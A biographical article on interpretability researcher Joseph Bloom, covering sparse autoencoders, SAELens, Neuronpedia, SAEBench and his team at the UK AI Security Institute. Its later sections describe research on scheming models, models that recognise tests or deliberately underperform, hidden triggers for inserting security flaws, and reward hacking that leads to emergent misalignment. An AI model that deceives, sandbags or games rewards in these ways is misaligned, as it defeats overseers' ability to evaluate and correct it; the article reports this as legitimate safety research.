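# Joseph Bloom's move from Decode Research to the UK AI Security Institute

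## From computational biology to independent research and MATS

Joseph Bloom is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal computations represent and how they produce its output. He worked independently through 2023, joined the mentorship programme MATS that winter, and in 2024 wrote the software library SAELens and co-founded Decode Research, a nonprofit that supports interpretability tools. He then joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, where MATS lists him as Head of Model Transparency.

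Bloom took a double degree in computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, and as a student he used machine learning to design and study proteins in a university lab. The lab lost its funding and he grew disenchanted with science. He enrolled in a one-year business analytics degree, planning on "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary). A few months before the course ended, a start-up in proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, offered him a job. He spent two years there writing Python and R packages, developing algorithms and publishing a paper that benchmarked the company's product.

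### AI safety or biosecurity

In mid-2022 Bloom read an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued that humanity would probably not survive the technology and could at best hope to fail with dignity. Bloom said in 2023 that the essay frightened him and that he stopped believing smarter people had the problem under control. He quit the start-up a few months later, with a grant of FTX money to pay for retraining.

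He had not yet settled on AI. He doubted that alignment research was open to someone like him, and he thought his background might make him more useful against engineered pandemics. So he tried both fields for two to three months, budgeting his time on a kanban task board. He took introductory AI safety courses and worked through deep learning tutorials. He found it harder to know what to do for biosecurity, but he read papers, took a few online courses and wrote out his own models of how a pandemic might cause human extinction. He also asked people in both fields plain questions until he thought it unlikely that he had missed a strong argument.

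Bloom chose to work on AI risk rather than biological risk for two reasons. He concluded that the AI field needed people for governance and machine learning engineering as well as deep theory, so his doubt about his own fitness mattered less. And in his models, the probability of extinction from biology was not high enough. The more dangerous a pathogen is, he reasoned, the less likely any given process is to produce it. A laboratory accident is quite plausible, but it is hard to see why a pathogen released unintentionally would happen to be capable of killing everyone. A deliberate attack would require a malicious group that could overcome serious technical obstacles. Bloom accepted that biology could produce global catastrophes, but he thought AI could plausibly end the species in the near term and biology could not.

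This reasoning depends heavily on treating extinction as much worse than a catastrophe with survivors. Bloom acknowledged that people could reasonably choose biosecurity if they gave less weight to the far future, or if they had a much stronger advantage in biology than in AI. He also declined to discuss in detail how much harm a designer could build into a pathogen. That was prudent, but outsiders cannot check this step, and the estimate depends on it more than on any other.

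### Gridworlds and spelling

In comments on his funding page from around mid-2023, Bloom wrote that DeepMind had interviewed him and decided not to proceed. Some commenters worried that he had no mentor. He agreed that mentorship was useful and said he would look for one, but he reported that at least one respected researcher thought independent work might be teaching him more than an organisation would. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, disagreed. Bloom was undecided and was considering a small collaboration with an organisation as a test.

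Meanwhile he became one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, an open-source package for examining the insides of transformers (the type of network behind language models), and led the career programme at ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers. He has said that helping Nanda with the package and Callum McDougall with the course led to many conversations and opportunities, though it was somewhat distracting.

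Manifund, a funding platform that gives individuals budgets to award as grants, says it gave Bloom $25,000 for his own research in July 2023, when he had been working independently for six months, and that the grant supported six more months of work. It was part of $51,400 in donations shown on Bloom's profile, which lists two of $25,000 and several small ones.

The research agenda was to understand small networks thoroughly before attempting large ones. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) studied a decision transformer, which learns from recordings of an agent's behaviour to predict the agent's next action. The agent moves through a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares. It starts next to a ball or a key, walks up a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the far end. It sees the first object only at the start, so the network has to use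 its record of earlier observations.

The network had learned a vector for each object at each position on the board. Among these vectors, Bloom and his collaborator Jay Bailey found a direction that separated keys from balls regardless of position, which they named the "instruction feature". They then used it to predict how to fool the network. If the true first object was a key, they added two balls elsewhere in the opening view. Most of these decoys shifted the preference for left or right about 80 to 90% as far as swapping the real object did. Directly shifting the network's internal values along the direction produced a similar pattern, and the decoys also fooled a second network trained on the same data. This is good evidence that the direction causally affected the network's choices. The account was still incomplete, because single decoys had uneven effects. In one configuration, a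 key in one square produced 43% of the effect of the full swap, while a key in another square produced only 3%.

Charlie Steiner, a reader, doubted that such a small model had much bearing on alignment. Bloom replied that the network had over a million parameters and resembled language models in architecture and training, so there was reason to expect the lessons to carry over. He added that finding features in actual language models with sparse autoencoders "seems highly tractable", which, if true, already weakened the case for starting with gridworlds.

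His next project did use a language model, GPT-J. Like other such models, GPT-J receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words) rather than as letters, yet it can often spell. In *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, Watkins and Bloom (2023) investigated where the model stores that knowledge. Matthew Watkins did most of the writing, and Bloom's suggestions largely directed the research. They trained 26 linear probes, one per letter. Each probe is a direction in the space of token vectors, chosen to pick out tokens that begin with its letter. The probe direction closest to a token's vector gave the correct first letter for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with 96.7% when GPT-J was prompted for the letter.

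A probe can succeed using a direction that the model itself doesn't use, so they tried removing that direction. Deleting the relevant component from a token's vector had little effect, and GPT-J still named the right first letter about 94.5% of the time. Reversing the component raised the error rate to 25.2%, and in 91% of those errors GPT-J named another letter in the token, most often the second. The directions evidently have something to do with spelling, though no one would have predicted that pattern of mistakes from the probes alone. Bloom concluded that locating a concept inside a model and predicting the effect of changing it are separate problems.

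### The change of direction

In a progress report posted on Manifund around January 2024, Bloom told his funders that his work in this period had gone more slowly than he expected. Before the gridworld result, he and Bailey had obtained several negative results from circuit-finding, which tries to trace the step-by-step algorithm a network uses to turn input into output. He blamed this partly on the way networks spread their processing over many components, and partly on his own mistaken intuitions about superposition, the tendency of networks to represent concepts along overlapping directions. Neither of his posts on the LessWrong forum had been especially popular. Other researchers gave some positive feedback but took the slow pace as a sign that he might need to change course.

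"I don't feel that I can claim we moved the needle", he wrote. He attributed this partly to the project's bet that interpretability would be harder in language models than it turned out to be. A gridworld is a sensible place to start if language models are too complicated to interpret, but in the second half of 2023 other groups were interpreting them with sparse autoencoders.

Before redirecting the grant, he asked his two main funders, whom he named as Marcus and Dylan, whether he could move to the new technique and to language models. He also checked with Nanda, and all three supported the change. The purpose stayed close to the original one, which was to learn what concepts a network uses so that researchers might one day recognise its goals. Bloom also had another six months of funding from Lightspeed Grants, and he declined MATS's money and its offer to reimburse his flights.

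MATS pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones. Bloom took part in its fifth cohort, in winter 2023-24, with Nanda as his mentor. Bloom's post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published on 2 February 2024, credits the Winter 2023-24 cohort and thanks members of "the MATS 5.0 cohort". *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, counts that winter as the programme's fifth iteration, and MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 63 fellows and 20 mentors. MATS's alumni page also places Bloom in cohort 5.0, but mistakenly attaches a description of the summer 2024 cohort, with about 90 fellows and 40 mentors.

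Nanda ran a remote training phase from 20 November to 22 December 2023. Thirty people took part, and ten were chosen, mainly on a two-week research sprint, for the main research phase in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Bloom said in the progress report that he had spent two months on sparse autoencoders, which fits these dates.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

While a network processes an input, it computes internal lists of numbers called activations. A single number in a list is seldom interpretable on its own, because many concepts share it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few recognisable parts.

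Call one activation *x*. The encoder subtracts a learned offset *b*, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a second offset *c* and sets every negative number to zero (the operation written ReLU):

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The output *f* is much longer than *x*. Each entry belongs to one latent, a learned direction that ideally stands for one concept, and its value measures how strongly that latent is active. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its value, sums the results and restores the offset:

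x̂ = Df + b

Here the columns of *D* are the directions and *x̂* is the reconstruction of the original activation. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ. With the first term alone, the SAE could reconstruct activations accurately using thousands of latents at once, and a person reading them would learn very little. Because every active latent adds to the penalty, the SAE learns to use only those that reduce the error by more than they increase the penalty. If λ is too high, many latents go "dead" and never activate. If it is too low, some activate on a large share of all text and seem to have no specific meaning.

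The formula uses sparsity as a proxy for whether people can understand a latent, which it does not measure directly. Bloom told his funders that it was unclear whether a process biased towards sparse answers would find the concepts the model actually uses. He compared SAEs to DNA sequencing and drew a test from the comparison. An accurately copied sequence should still work when put back into the organism, so activations rebuilt by an SAE should leave the model's performance intact. He reported that they reduced it somewhat.

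### The GPT-2 Small SAEs

In February 2024, Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early twelve-layer OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily. He trained one SAE for each layer on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The stream holds 768 numbers for each token, and each SAE has 32 times as many latents, or 24,576. The encoder and decoder matrices together therefore hold about 38 million weights per SAE. Bloom trained the SAEs on 300 million tokens of web text with λ set to 0.00008.

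The results for five of the layers, numbered from zero, illustrate the trade-off. The last column measures the model's error in predicting the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The unmodified model scores about 3.3.

| Layer | Variance explained | Average active latents per token | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 |
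| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |

At layer 6, about 50 of the 24,576 latents accounted for most of the variation in a typical activation. Some latents were easy to interpret. One in layer 2 responded to "President" and raised the probability of presidents' first names, and one in layer 5 responded to short passages of thanks or apology.

Bloom had worried beforehand about the cost of computing. He had told his funders that one SAE might take 12 hours at $3 an hour, so a set of twelve would cost $432 (he rounded it to $400). He called this a lower bound because a real project would involve repeated runs. By February he had cut the training time to about three hours. He credited advice from Anthropic's interpretability team and others, including a better starting value for the offset *b* and ghost gradients, a technique for reviving dead latents.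 He also estimated that an earlier 20-hour run had cost about $10 on a single A6000 graphics card. At that hourly rate, the twelve final runs would cost less than $20.

The ghost gradients implementation had a bug. Someone pointed it out within a day of the post, and Bloom ran further experiments and corrected the text. The SAEs were still good. He had reduced the number of latents when he introduced the technique, which hid the bug because a smaller SAE has fewer dead latents anyway.

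A more serious problem appeared when another researcher tried to reproduce the scores and got a prediction loss of 5.95 at layer 1, where Bloom had reported 3.33. Bloom put the chance of a simple bug at 80%. Logan Riggs, a fellow researcher, traced the discrepancy to passage length. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and they deteriorated sharply on longer ones. The other researcher matched his results after cutting the passages to 128 tokens. The published numbers were right under Bloom's test conditions, but they would have misled anyone who applied the SAEs to ordinary long documents. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists the context size of 128 in its configuration for the layer 6 SAE.

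Another reader questioned whether even the short-passage scores were "pretty good", noting that an increase of 0.3 in prediction loss was roughly the gap between a language model with 410 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion. One reply pointed out that differences in training text and tokens make that comparison loose, but Bloom largely accepted the criticism. He proposed saying instead that the scores were good compared with his own earlier results, and said it bothered him that SAEs did not preserve more of the model's performance.

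He released the SAEs along with the training code that grew into SAELens, and warned readers that his codebase was "pretty crazy right now".

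## Building SAELens and co-founding Decode Research

SAELens began as the code Bloom wrote to train his own SAEs during MATS. He named the repository *MATS SAE Training* and wrote in its README that he hadn't planned to share it, but other people had found it useful, so he would "slowly transition it to be a more serious repo". At the time, he no longer knew whether his early tests worked, he had neglected the tutorials, and he kept his own research code in a folder beside the parts meant for other people. Callum McDougall had written the visualisation code, which Bloom adapted with permission.

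David Chanin, a researcher at University College London, turned the code into an installable package called sae_lens and automated its releases. Contributors also added type checks and more tests, according to the change log kept by Safety CLI, a company that scans Python packages for security flaws. According to piwheels' *sae lens* release list, version 0.1.0 came out on 6 April 2024 and version 1.0.0 three weeks later. Nineteen versions had come out by 8 May, three of them on a single day.

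The package page for a later 2024 version, *SAE Lens* 3.9.2, lists Bloom and Chanin as maintainers. Bloom and Chanin (2024) asked users to cite the two of them for *SAELens* when the repository was still under Bloom's personal account. The repository now belongs to Decode Research, and the requested citation also includes Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong.

### From a model to a single latent

A researcher starts by loading a language model and choosing where inside it to read activations. An SAE works properly only at the location where it was trained, and the labels for these locations are easy to misread. In Bloom's GPT-2 set, "layer 1" means the residual stream as it enters layer 1, after one block of processing. When another researcher failed to reproduce his scores, Bloom at first thought they had most likely read the wrong activations. The early code also required users to look up the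 length of the activation list and enter it by hand.

The next step is to load an SAE. In early 2024, users had to assemble a long file name, download the file from the model-hosting site Hugging Face and pass it to a special loader. Bloom and Chanin replaced this with one command that takes the names of a release and an SAE within it. Bloom wrote part of the change and left Chanin to finish it, according to the log on Safety CLI.

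Loading someone else's SAE was harder when each group had its own code. In the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom reported loading another researcher's SAE into his program and getting terrible results. He decided that the two programs treated the offset *b* differently, and adding it back seemed to solve the problem. But the other researcher's code already handled the offset as Bloom's did. When Bloom tried his correction on the whole set of SAEs, it helped some and not others, and he withdrew the explanation.

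If no suitable SAE exists, the researcher has to train one. The example in Bloom's early README has thirty settings, including the learning rate, the sparsity penalty and the rule for deciding whether a latent is dead. The program runs text through the model, collects activations from about 500,000 tokens, shuffles them so that each training batch draws on many passages, and collects more once half have been used. Without a library, each researcher had to write this code and then find settings that worked. Bloom said that avoiding both dead and overactive latents had felt like "a bit of an art form".

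Shared defaults can also spread mistakes. Bloom told users that training on longer passages should in theory work better, but that 128-token passages took less compute. The GPT-2 SAEs that deteriorated on longer documents had been trained at that length, so anyone who copied his example risked the same weakness.

Once the researcher has a model and an SAE, they can turn activations into latents. The documentation for Decode Research's *SAELens* gives an example with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that produces 2,304 numbers per token at the chosen layer. The "encode" command converts these numbers into about 16,000 latent values, most of them zero, and the "decode" command converts those values back into 2,304 numbers. Originally one command did both. Splitting it made it simpler to stop at the latents or to change one before rebuilding the activation.

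To check the reconstruction, the researcher puts the decoded activation back into the model and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Such checks were not yet standardized in February 2024. Bloom's formula for variance explained left out a step (subtracting the average activation), though correcting it hardly changed his figures. He and the other researcher also scaled their reconstruction errors differently, so the raw numbers weren't comparable. Shared evaluation code ensures that two people reporting the same measure have calculated it the same way, even if the formula is wrong.

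The last step is to inspect single latents, which researchers do with a dashboard, a page that shows the passages on which a latent is most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Anthropic devised the format and McDougall reproduced it as open-source software. Generating the pages was slow, and at the February release Bloom had them for every latent in layers 2 and 10 but only for the first 5,000 in layer 5. He warned that the strongest examples can mislead, because a latent that seems to represent one concept when it is most active may respond to other things when it is less active. To check for this, a reader needs to test the latent on new text, which a downloaded page does not allow.

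SAELens's frequent releases got improvements to researchers quickly, but they broke code that had worked a few months earlier. The page for *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, a "quick and dirty" set trained with the library, includes loading instructions that its author has since marked as out of date. Version 6 came with a guide to help users adapt to changes in training and loading.

### Neuronpedia drops its game

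Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had built privacy and consumer apps, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. A neuron is one of the numbers a network computes. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how the site grew into a full game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at the text that activated a neuron and proposed an explanation, which a language model then scored. Lin hoped to use the results to train models that could explain neurons accurately.

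Each score cost about $0.24, and Lin told early players that he was paying for them himself. He limited each player to three new explanations a day and later raised the limit to ten. The game eventually collected more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

After Bloom published his GPT-2 SAEs, Lin commented that he had generated data for about the first 3,000 latents in each of the twelve layers, roughly an eighth of the total, and put them on Neuronpedia. He hoped Bloom didn't mind. He didn't know how to credit Bloom, so he labelled the set "res-jb", for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Visitors could browse the latents by layer, propose explanations and have them scored. Lin was still working on search and a way for people to test latents on their own text. Bloom linked to the site from the top of his post, and Neuronpedia later added the rest of the latents.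 In 2026, its *0-RES-JB* page still offers all 24,576 from the first layer.

In early 2024 Neuronpedia closed the game and turned to supporting interpretability researchers, a change Lin credits to Bloom's direction. The game had done reasonably well by its own measure, but Lin concluded that it served only one part of one research question. A site that hosted SAEs could help anyone who trained or studied them.

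Lin and Bloom announced the new Neuronpedia on 25 March 2024. Lin worked full-time on engineering, design and product, while Bloom, who was still at MATS, helped with high-level direction and product management. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce long-term risks, had given the site a year of funding. Lin and Bloom did not state the amount.

They defended the project by comparing it to the shared databases of genes and proteins that biologists rely on. They expected to build some features that nobody would want and others that would be useful only until researchers settled a particular question. They declined to call Neuronpedia an AI safety organisation, describing it as a test of whether such a site could speed up valuable research. They also considered what would happen if SAEs turned out to be a poor method, saying that they were "cautiously optimistic" and that the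 site should help people find out sooner.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete. A public site lets sceptics examine thousands of latents without training anything, but it also makes one method much more convenient than the alternatives, which could keep researchers using that method longer than the results justify.

### The organisation and its money

Bloom and Lin co-founded Decode Research to support this work. They do not appear to have published a founding date, but they probably founded it between the March announcement, in which Bloom described himself as an independent researcher, and the second half of 2024, when the organisation was applying for grants under its own name. A 2024 grant request on Manifund lists the team as Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges. Bloom called himself a co-founder later that year, and Neel Nanda has called Lin one. It is less clear whether Tigges, who later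 left, was also a founder.

Decode's legal home is Ashgro Inc., a fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives and administers donations for projects without charitable status of their own. Decode's donation page describes "Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more" as hosted at Ashgro. An April 2025 version of Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* names a separate company, Neuronpedia LLC, as the website's operator and states that it has no plans to make money from the site. The word "nonprofit" therefore fits the sponsored project better than it fits Neuronpedia LLC.

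The largest funding figure, more than $500,000, comes from a late 2024 funding proposal by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom himself in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*. It covers money that projects associated with Bloom received through Decode and Neuronpedia. The proposal does not break the sum down by donor, so it may already include the Long-Term Future Fund's grant and others.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends $133,000 in general support for Decode Research, payable to Ashgro. The donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In this process, several advisers estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and the donor decides how much weight to give each adviser. The main track's advisers accounted for $86,000 of Decode's total, and a simulated adviser that averaged everyone's estimates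 accounted for the other $47,000. Two specialised tracks, on freedom and fairness, recommended nothing for Decode. The fund cautioned that some recommended grants might fall through, but Lin thanked it by name in March 2025, so Decode very likely received the money.

### Forty million dashboards

In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of two Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of a third, larger one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training such a suite was holding back research outside industry. The release removed that cost, but researchers still needed a way to look through the latents.

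Decode planned to generate 40 million dashboards for Neuronpedia, about 136 times the number of latents in Bloom's whole GPT-2 set, and to have a language model write a short explanation of each latent. Each dashboard requires running the model under study over a large body of text and recording where the latent is active. The GPT-2 dashboards had used about 3.1 million tokens, and the Gemma models are far larger than GPT-2 Small. Decode had made about 20% of the dashboards, roughly 8 million, when it asked for money on Manifund. It intended to spend the whole grant on computing.

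Nanda had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. He had mentored Bloom at MATS and worked on Gemma Scope, so he knew the work unusually well and had an interest in its success. Austin Chen of Manifund also supported the grant, but found the write-up "a bit sparse" and asked Decode to publish the data when it finished. Lin apologised. He had held back details in case Google DeepMind wanted them kept private, but added them once he realised the project was already public.

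By March 2025, Neuronpedia held more than 60 million latents and similar units from eleven models, and over 50 million explanations. Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of its data that month. The totals could include the planned 40 million, but it is unclear from them how many came from Gemma Scope.

### SAEBench and the usual training scores

The March 2024 announcement had listed quality control as future work, because researchers were sharing SAEs with little indication of how good they were. Researchers usually compared SAEs by how accurately each one reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. These scores take little computation, but they do not directly measure whether an SAE is useful.

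Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. One of the eight was a standard reconstruction score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here *H* is the model's normal prediction loss, *H\** is its loss with the reconstructed activation, and *H₀* is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If the three values are 3.3, 3.5 and 10, the score is 6.5 divided by 6.7, or 97%.

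The other measures are closer to what a researcher might want from an SAE:

- **Automated interpretability:** a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which passages will activate the latent.
- **Sparse probing:** a simple classifier tries to detect a known concept, such as positive sentiment, from one or a few latents.
- **Feature absorption:** the test looks for latents that seem to represent a general concept but fail on some examples because a more specific latent has taken them over.
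- **RAVEL:** the researcher edits latents to change one fact while preserving related ones. The model might come to place Paris in Japan but should still answer that Parisians speak French.
- **Unlearning:** the researcher suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** a classifier has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and the researcher deletes a few latents to remove the clue.
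- **Targeted probe perturbation:** the researcher deletes the latents for one concept and checks that classifiers for other concepts still work.

The usual scores did not reliably predict the others. With fewer than 100 active latents per token, a type called BatchTopK reconstructed activations best. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in nested groups, reconstructed them less well but did best on five of the eight measures in the typical range of 40 to 200 active latents. A researcher who wanted to separate concepts and chose by reconstruction alone would have picked the wrong SAE. The ReLU type, which Bloom had used for GPT-2, came last on loss recovered and trailed on most tests of separating concepts.

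Increasing SAE size from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most SAE types it worsened absorption and made spurious correlations harder to remove. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large SAEs split a concept among many narrow latents, so that deleting a few no longer removes it. They found no single best level of sparsity and suggested 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise.

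The results come mainly from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations, possibly because the model represents the tested concepts too weakly. Most of the tests also need labeled concepts, which cover only a small share of an SAE's latents. Methods that don't use SAEs did better on several tasks. SAEBench is therefore good evidence about which SAE to choose for a given purpose, but much weaker evidence that an SAE is the right tool.

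Decode mostly contributed infrastructure. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project, while Bloom, Lin and Tigges helped build and maintain the software. Lin also made the results browser on Neuronpedia. Karvonen and Rager trained the SAEs with a different library, dictionary_learning, so SAELens had not become the field's only standard.

### Research or infrastructure

In 2024, Bloom both ran his own experiments and worked on tools. The arrangement with Lin gave him a say in Neuronpedia without making him its full-time engineer, and he kept publishing. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists him on three workshop papers that year, all about SAEs. He also supervised newer researchers through two training programmes, LASR and PIBBSS. He does not seem to have explained publicly how he weighed research against tool-building.

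The case for infrastructure was that one person's work could save time for hundreds of others, but this depended on SAEs being worth using. A reader of the March announcement had worried that SAEs might find patterns in the text a model processes and miss the structure of the model itself. If so, better tools would help people study the wrong thing faster, and only research could show whether that was happening.

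Bloom's project with Matthew Clarke and Hardik Bhatnagar addressed part of this worry. They investigated whether some latents make more sense in groups than individually. Early results suggested that certain groups might track a continuous quantity, such as how far into a web address a token is, which no single latent would represent well. They requested at least $6,400, mostly for a month of living expenses for Clarke and Bhatnagar. Bloom would meet them for one or two hours a week.

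Bloom supported the request by comparing SAEs to a microscope that researchers were still perfecting. They could not yet tell which parts of the image were real and which were "scratches on the lens", or artifacts of the method. He wanted the project to examine one of these artifacts.

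## Joining the UK AI Security Institute

Bloom moved to AISI between late 2024 and April 2025. In the late 2024 funding proposal he described himself as a co-founder of Decode Research, which would have been true even if he had already left. A paper published in January 2025 listed Decode as his affiliation, but authors often name the place where they did the work, so he may have left by then. By 24 April 2025, he had written on his forum profile that he ran AISI's White Box Evaluations Team, and he mentioned Decode only as past work.

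Neither Bloom nor AISI seems to have announced the move. Bloom did not mention it in the titles of his forum posts from that period, and AISI's blog has no entry about it. On 24 January 2025 he published a short post with Geoffrey Irving, a senior scientist at AISI, so the two were working together by then, but the post doesn't give Bloom's employer.

Bloom may well have filled a vacancy that AISI advertised in *Interpretability Researcher*, an undated job posting for someone to lead a "brand-new Mechanistic Interpretability team". The team would study how to tell whether a model is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. Its possible tasks included training SAEs or adapting open-source ones, which Bloom had spent the previous year making easier. His April profile describes a very similar team, but the advertisement does not name him, and neither he nor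 AISI appears to have confirmed that he filled the vacancy.

AISI used its old name, the AI Safety Institute, in that advertisement. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and Bloom could have joined before or after the change.

### What the institute offered

AISI is a research body within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced AI models, often before their release, and advises ministers on the risks. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 advertisement for Bloom's team, AISI offers recruits ample computing power, early access to several companies' models and direct contact with the prime minister's office. An older advertisement put the computing power at 5,448 Nvidia Grace-Hopper chips, whereas Decode had needed a grant to finish its dashboards.

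Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. He had expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he thought most of the useful research needed a company's resources. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called that view "a bad take". He wrote that companies have an advantage in some research, but their safety teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, which leaves plenty for independent researchers to try.

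Bloom does not appear to have published his reasons for joining. The closest statement is from May 2026, more than a year after the move, when he advertised jobs on his team and a reader asked him to justify his enthusiasm. He replied in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* with what he called his personal views. He argued that if politicians become willing to act on AI, it will matter a great deal whether governments know how to regulate it, and the UK could be influential. If they don't, he argued, AISI can still make good practice easier for companies and expose safety measures that fail.

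He also thought AISI had good incentives. Its staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, and many senior staff could work at a leading AI company but choose not to, so they have little reason to impress one. He believed the pressures to overstate and understate risk roughly cancelled out. He gave no evidence for this, and he was recruiting at the time. The reply explains why he thought other people should apply, which may differ from why he joined.

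### From white-box evaluations to Model Transparency

The name of Bloom's team changed at least twice. It was White Box Evaluations in April 2025. In July, he and Alan Cooney introduced a research update from the White Box Control team, which their colleague Sid Black lists among his posts. By March 2026, the team was called Model Transparency. AISI doesn't seem to have explained the changes, and it is unclear whether it renamed one team or reorganised several.

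The team's work broadened over the same period. In 2025 Bloom described it as primarily a mechanistic interpretability team. According to the 2026 advertisement, the team uses both white-box methods, which examine a model's internal computations, and black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. The stated aim is to keep tests and monitoring reliable as models become harder to understand. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested, or write out reasoning that does not match how it reached its answer. SAEs are one of the techniques listed in the advertisement, along with probes and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

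New recruits might use reasoning records that several companies share with AISI to build a benchmark for how well people can monitor models by reading the models' written reasoning. They might also review a company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before the company decides whether to release the system. Bloom has said the team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The team has also published work on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and on models that deliberately underperform in tests.

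Bloom very probably still leads the team. A copy of his profile from 22 November 2026 says that he runs it, though the profile may have been out of date. Irving announced in May 2026 that he would leave AISI for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He planned to remain an adviser to the institute. The advertisement, which closed on 7 June, describes him as the adviser to Bloom's team, so he may have continued in that role. Neither man seems to have said publicly how Irving's departure affected the team. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser, became the institute's director in August.

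### Questions for the Alignment Project

In August 2025 Bloom posted a list of interpretability questions for the Alignment Project, through which AISI and its partners fund outside research. By February 2026 the project had selected 60 proposals and raised its total funding to £27 million.

The first questions in AISI's *Interpretability* are about lie detection. A probe that seems to detect lying might be tracking something else, such as the model's estimate of what the user believes. A detector might also stop working if developers train a model against it, even unintentionally. One proposal is to monitor a model's activations while questioning it. The questions would draw out a specific claim, and the activations might reveal that the claim is a lie even if it sounds convincing.

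Several questions came directly out of work on SAEs. AISI cites research by Chanin and colleagues on the "holes" that feature absorption leaves in a latent. Bloom has pointed out elsewhere that these holes make it harder to trace how a model spells, because a researcher would need to include both the general latent for words that begin with E and many exceptions, such as a separate latent for "Europe".

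Future models may make dashboards less useful too. If a model does much of its reasoning without writing tokens, it is unclear what a dashboard should show. AISI also asks whether SAEs can work on superhuman systems, whose concepts may be unfamiliar to people, and suggests chess programs and biological models as test cases.

Other questions concern changing a model's activations while it runs. Researchers might suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, or change one of its beliefs to see how it would behave if the new belief were true. AISI noted that nobody had yet made such interventions a reliable, central technique.

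The last group comes from Bloom's January post with Irving, *Eliciting bad contexts*. A model might write sound code in one setting but insert a security flaw in another, and the question is whether researchers who have the first setting can find the second. They can easily check a candidate by running the model on it, but finding one is hard because the number of possible texts is practically unlimited.

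Bloom proposed using the model's internals to guide the search. A researcher would first look for a direction in the activations that produces the bad behaviour, using a method Andrew Mack had demonstrated. They could then run the model on many ordinary texts and collect those that activate the direction most strongly. These texts might look nothing like the original setting, so Bloom suggested editing the original text step by step to increase the activation. Other researchers had already done this for single neurons, and he thought it would extend easily to SAE latents. He did not claim the full method worked yet.

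One reader objected that enough optimisation can make a language model say almost anything. They cited a result that an attacker who controls the vector at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output, with a 50% success rate. A search could therefore turn up endless jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and reveal little about what the model would do in normal use. Irving and Bloom had anticipated part of this objection, and thought a bad context could be meaningfully distinguished from a jailbreak, but they had no precise definition. Another reader doubted that a model stores a list of the situations in which it would misbehave, since it may have to work out whether to misbehave each time. If so, there may be no single direction to find in advance.

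### Reward hacking and misalignment

The team's largest published experiment with Bloom as an author in early 2026 tested a finding by Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company had reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Such cheating is called reward hacking, because the model obtains the reward without doing the work, and the wider misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not tell whether the result was specific to Anthropic's models and training methods. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore tried to reproduce it with open models and publish the code.

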